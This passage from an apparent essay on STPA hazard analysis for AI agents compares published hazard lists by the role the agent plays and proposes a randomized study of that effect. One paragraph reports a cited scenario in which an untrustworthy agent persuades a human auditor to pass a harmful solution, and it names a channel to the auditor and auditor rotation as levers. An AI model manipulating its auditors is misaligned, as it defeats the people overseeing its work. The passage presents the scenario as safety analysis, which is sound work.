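The drawing can also affect which hazards an analyst notices. An analyst who started with only H-1 and H-2 would probably see, while working through the suspension command, that the team could stop the agent after it makes a payment but before it records it, and would add H-3. Carlucci and colleagues' archetypes include this kind of problem, where a command interrupts an operation and leaves the system in a corrupted state. An analyst with only the first drawing might never think of it. But a power cut between the same two steps would leave the records just as wrong, so H-3 belongs on the list for all three drawings.

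So the claim that roles leave hazards unchanged applies to a correct and complete analysis, but analysts with one drawing and limited time may list different hazards depending on the role drawn.

### Why the published lists differ anyway

Published hazard lists come from different systems, with different tools and losses. A list that starts from the chat monitor's single loss will be shorter than one that starts from the hiking assistant's 145 losses, whatever the model does.

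The analyses also set different boundaries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* stops at the edge of the AI company, while Hong and colleagues deliberately look past the usual boundary because they think fixing one in advance limits the risks and solutions that analysts consider.

The analysts also differ in how finely they divide hazards. The chat monitor has one hazard and the hiking assistant has 50, far above the handbook's guideline. People supervised how finely GPT-4o merged the hiking hazards, and other supervisors could have stopped at 30 or 100. Some of these hazards nearly repeat the loss they lead to. For example, one hazard is that the system does not support customisation, and its loss is a lack of personalisation.

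Wording can make these differences look like effects of the role. The table rewrites the refund hazards in the style of three published lists.

| Refund hazard in a published style | The style comes from | What the handbook would call it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends money to customers who are owed nothing | *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | H-1, narrowed to one culprit |
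| The clerk has a wrong recommendation | Schulker's slides on the military question-answering system | A possible cause of H-1 or H-2 |
| The refund limit does not match the agent's error rate | Carlucci and colleagues | A weak safeguard, and so a possible cause of H-1 |

All three rows could describe the same 50 dollars going to the same customer, even though the left column alone might suggest that a model in charge of tools overpays, an advisor misleads and a governed model escapes its limits.

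### The published analyses, sorted by role

The next table compares the eight analyses by the role they examine. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and Carlucci and colleagues appear twice because they examine commands in both directions.

| Role | Evidence | Who acts unsafely | Typical causes | Where the remedy falls | What the analyses tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
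| Tool controller | Doshi and colleagues; Walsh and colleagues; parts of Carlucci and colleagues and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | The agent | Valid commands with the wrong content or order; missing knowledge about who may see what; misleading surroundings | At the tool, where a program checks each call | Commands the agent should have given; people who set its limits badly |
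| Advisor | Schulker's slides; *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | The person, although the published lists mostly name the software | Wrong or missing information; too much trust; no second source | In the person's screen, workload and access to the facts | The person's own decision to accept or reject |
| Governed process | Hong and colleagues; Barrett and colleagues; parts of Carlucci and colleagues and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | Managers, engineers and safety staff | Delay; commercial pressure; outdated knowledge of the model | In authority, deadlines, alerts and audits | The agent's own commands; people harmed by too much control |

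The third column is close to true by definition. If an analyst examines the operations team's commands, any unsafe commands found will be that team's. The causes and remedies also follow partly from that choice, because commercial pressure affects people but not payment systems.

The last column is different because STPA does not force analysts to miss these things. Analysts using the method check every controller for missing commands, and they can add a loss for people harmed by a needless shutdown. These gaps might come from the role, if drawing the agent on top leads analysts to think about what it does and forget what it fails to do. They might equally come from the few people who wrote the analyses.

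The remedies suggest that one drawing is rarely enough. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes an untrustworthy agent that persuades a human auditor to pass a harmful solution. The causes include a channel through which the agent can address the auditor, and a lack of auditor rotation, which would stop the agent building a relationship with one person. An analyst who drew only the agent's commands would be more likely to think of closing the channel, a software change, while one who drew only the auditor's manager would be more likely to think of rotating auditors, a staffing change.

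### What else could explain the pattern

The eight analyses differ in system, losses, boundary, wording and analysts as well as in the agent's role, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the role.

The use of language models to help with the analysis is the most awkward of these confounds, because it varies with the agent's role. The two studies that mainly examine tool controllers don't report using a model, but three of the others used one. If the lists for governed models seem to include more causes, that may be partly because GPT-4o or a similar model suggested some of them. Format has a similar effect, because the two tool-controller studies are a five-page paper and a set of slides, neither of which has room for a full table.

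Using language models for the analysis may also make the hazard lists more alike. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* comes with starter packs that list common losses, hazards and controllers for cars, medicine, aviation and industry. The packs are meant to stop the model inventing things, and the tool can choose one automatically from the system description. Two teams that used the same pack, one for an advisor and one for a tool controller, would begin with the same hazards.

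The hazard lists also depend on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts would plausibly draw other structures, and they regard such variation as normal for qualitative methods. They say these methods exist to make judgements open to audit, and they offer their results as "one defensible application of each method". If two teams would produce different lists for the same agent in the same role, then a difference between one advisor study and one tool-controller study could be ordinary variation between teams, so it is risky to read much into a single pair of studies.

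Thomas's four classes of scenario are meant to reduce this variation, but Carlucci and colleagues used them and still added their warning.

### A test that would isolate the role

None of the eight analyses varies the role while keeping the system fixed, although other studies may have done so. Carlucci and colleagues come closest by examining commands to and from one agent against one list of hazards. But a kill command to the agent and a shell command from it differ in far more than direction. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* keeps the system fixed and varies the language model that analyses it, which changed the number of UCAs from 48 to 224. An effect of the role would have to be distinguishable from variation of that size.

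A test needs a system that can be drawn in all three ways. The refund shop fits if the agent fills in each refund, the clerk approves it with one click and the operations team can suspend the agent. An analyst would draw the agent as an advisor if they believed the clerk reads the requests, as a tool controller if they believed the clerk clicks without reading, and as a governed process if they were interested in the operations team. Every participant could therefore receive the same written description, and only the diagram would differ.

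Researchers would randomly assign trained analysts to one of the three diagrams and give them all the same two losses. Half of the analysts would write their hazards before seeing the diagram and half afterwards. All of them would then complete STPA's third and fourth steps, and could revise their hazards as they went. Either no analyst would use a language model, or the researchers would also randomly assign which analysts do.

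The researchers would plant flaws in the description, perhaps four in each loop. These could include the delivery company's early "returned" mark, the slow rejection form and the dashboard that shows only daily totals. They could then count how many flaws each analyst found in each loop.

To handle the wording problem, judges who do not know which diagram an analyst had would rewrite every hazard in the handbook's form, without component names, and then match the lists. A simple measure is the number of hazards that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct hazards across both. If two analysts list six hazards each and share four, they have eight distinct hazards between them and score 0.5.

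The main comparison is between pairs of analysts who had the same diagram and pairs who had different ones. If both kinds of pair average 0.5, the diagram has no detectable effect on hazards. If pairs with different diagrams average 0.3 while the others average 0.5, it does. Analysts who wrote their hazards before seeing the diagram provide a baseline, because it cannot have influenced their first lists. If the gap appears only among analysts who saw the diagram first, then writing hazards first, as the handbook prescribes, prevents the agent's role in the diagram from affecting them. If the revised lists of the analysts who wrote hazards first also differ by diagram, then the role affects hazards through what analysts notice later, as with H-3.

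The planted flaws would probably show a stronger effect. An analyst whose diagram puts the operations team at the top has an obvious reason to look at the dashboard but little reason to look at the rejection form. If each diagram mostly reveals the flaws in its own loop, that would be a good reason to draw all three, even when the hazards are identical.

The number of analysts needed depends on how much their results vary. By a common rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if each group has 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² members. The three runs without standing instructions in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* had a standard deviation of 26 UCAs. If people varied as much, detecting a difference of 26 UCAs between two diagrams would take 16 analysts per diagram, or 48 for all three. Detecting a difference of 13 would take 192 in total. These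 figures are rough because three runs of a program are weak evidence of how much people vary, and the overlap between hazard lists may vary more or less than the count of UCAs.

Skilled analysts are also scarce. Thomas says people need training and practice with a qualified instructor before they are proficient. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a pilot at Google occupied two engineers part-time for five months. The refund shop is far smaller than a Google service and might take a day or two to analyze, but a study that needs 48 trained people for two days is still expensive.

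Language models could take the test at almost no cost, and the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* can already compare two saved analyses without calling a model. This would be a sensible pilot because it would show whether the planted flaws are too easy to find and whether the matching rules work. But it would measure how a diagram influences a language model, and people may respond differently.

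Even a large study of this kind would not show which role the shop should give its agent, because all three diagrams show the same working arrangement. Doshi and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a setting that developers choose according to how likely and how severe the risks are. To base that choice on evidence, the shop would have to vary who issues refunds. It could let the agent issue refunds for a random half of the requests and have a clerk decide the other half on the agent's advice, with a low limit on each refund during the trial. It would then count the wrong payments (H-1) and missed deadlines (H-2) in each half.
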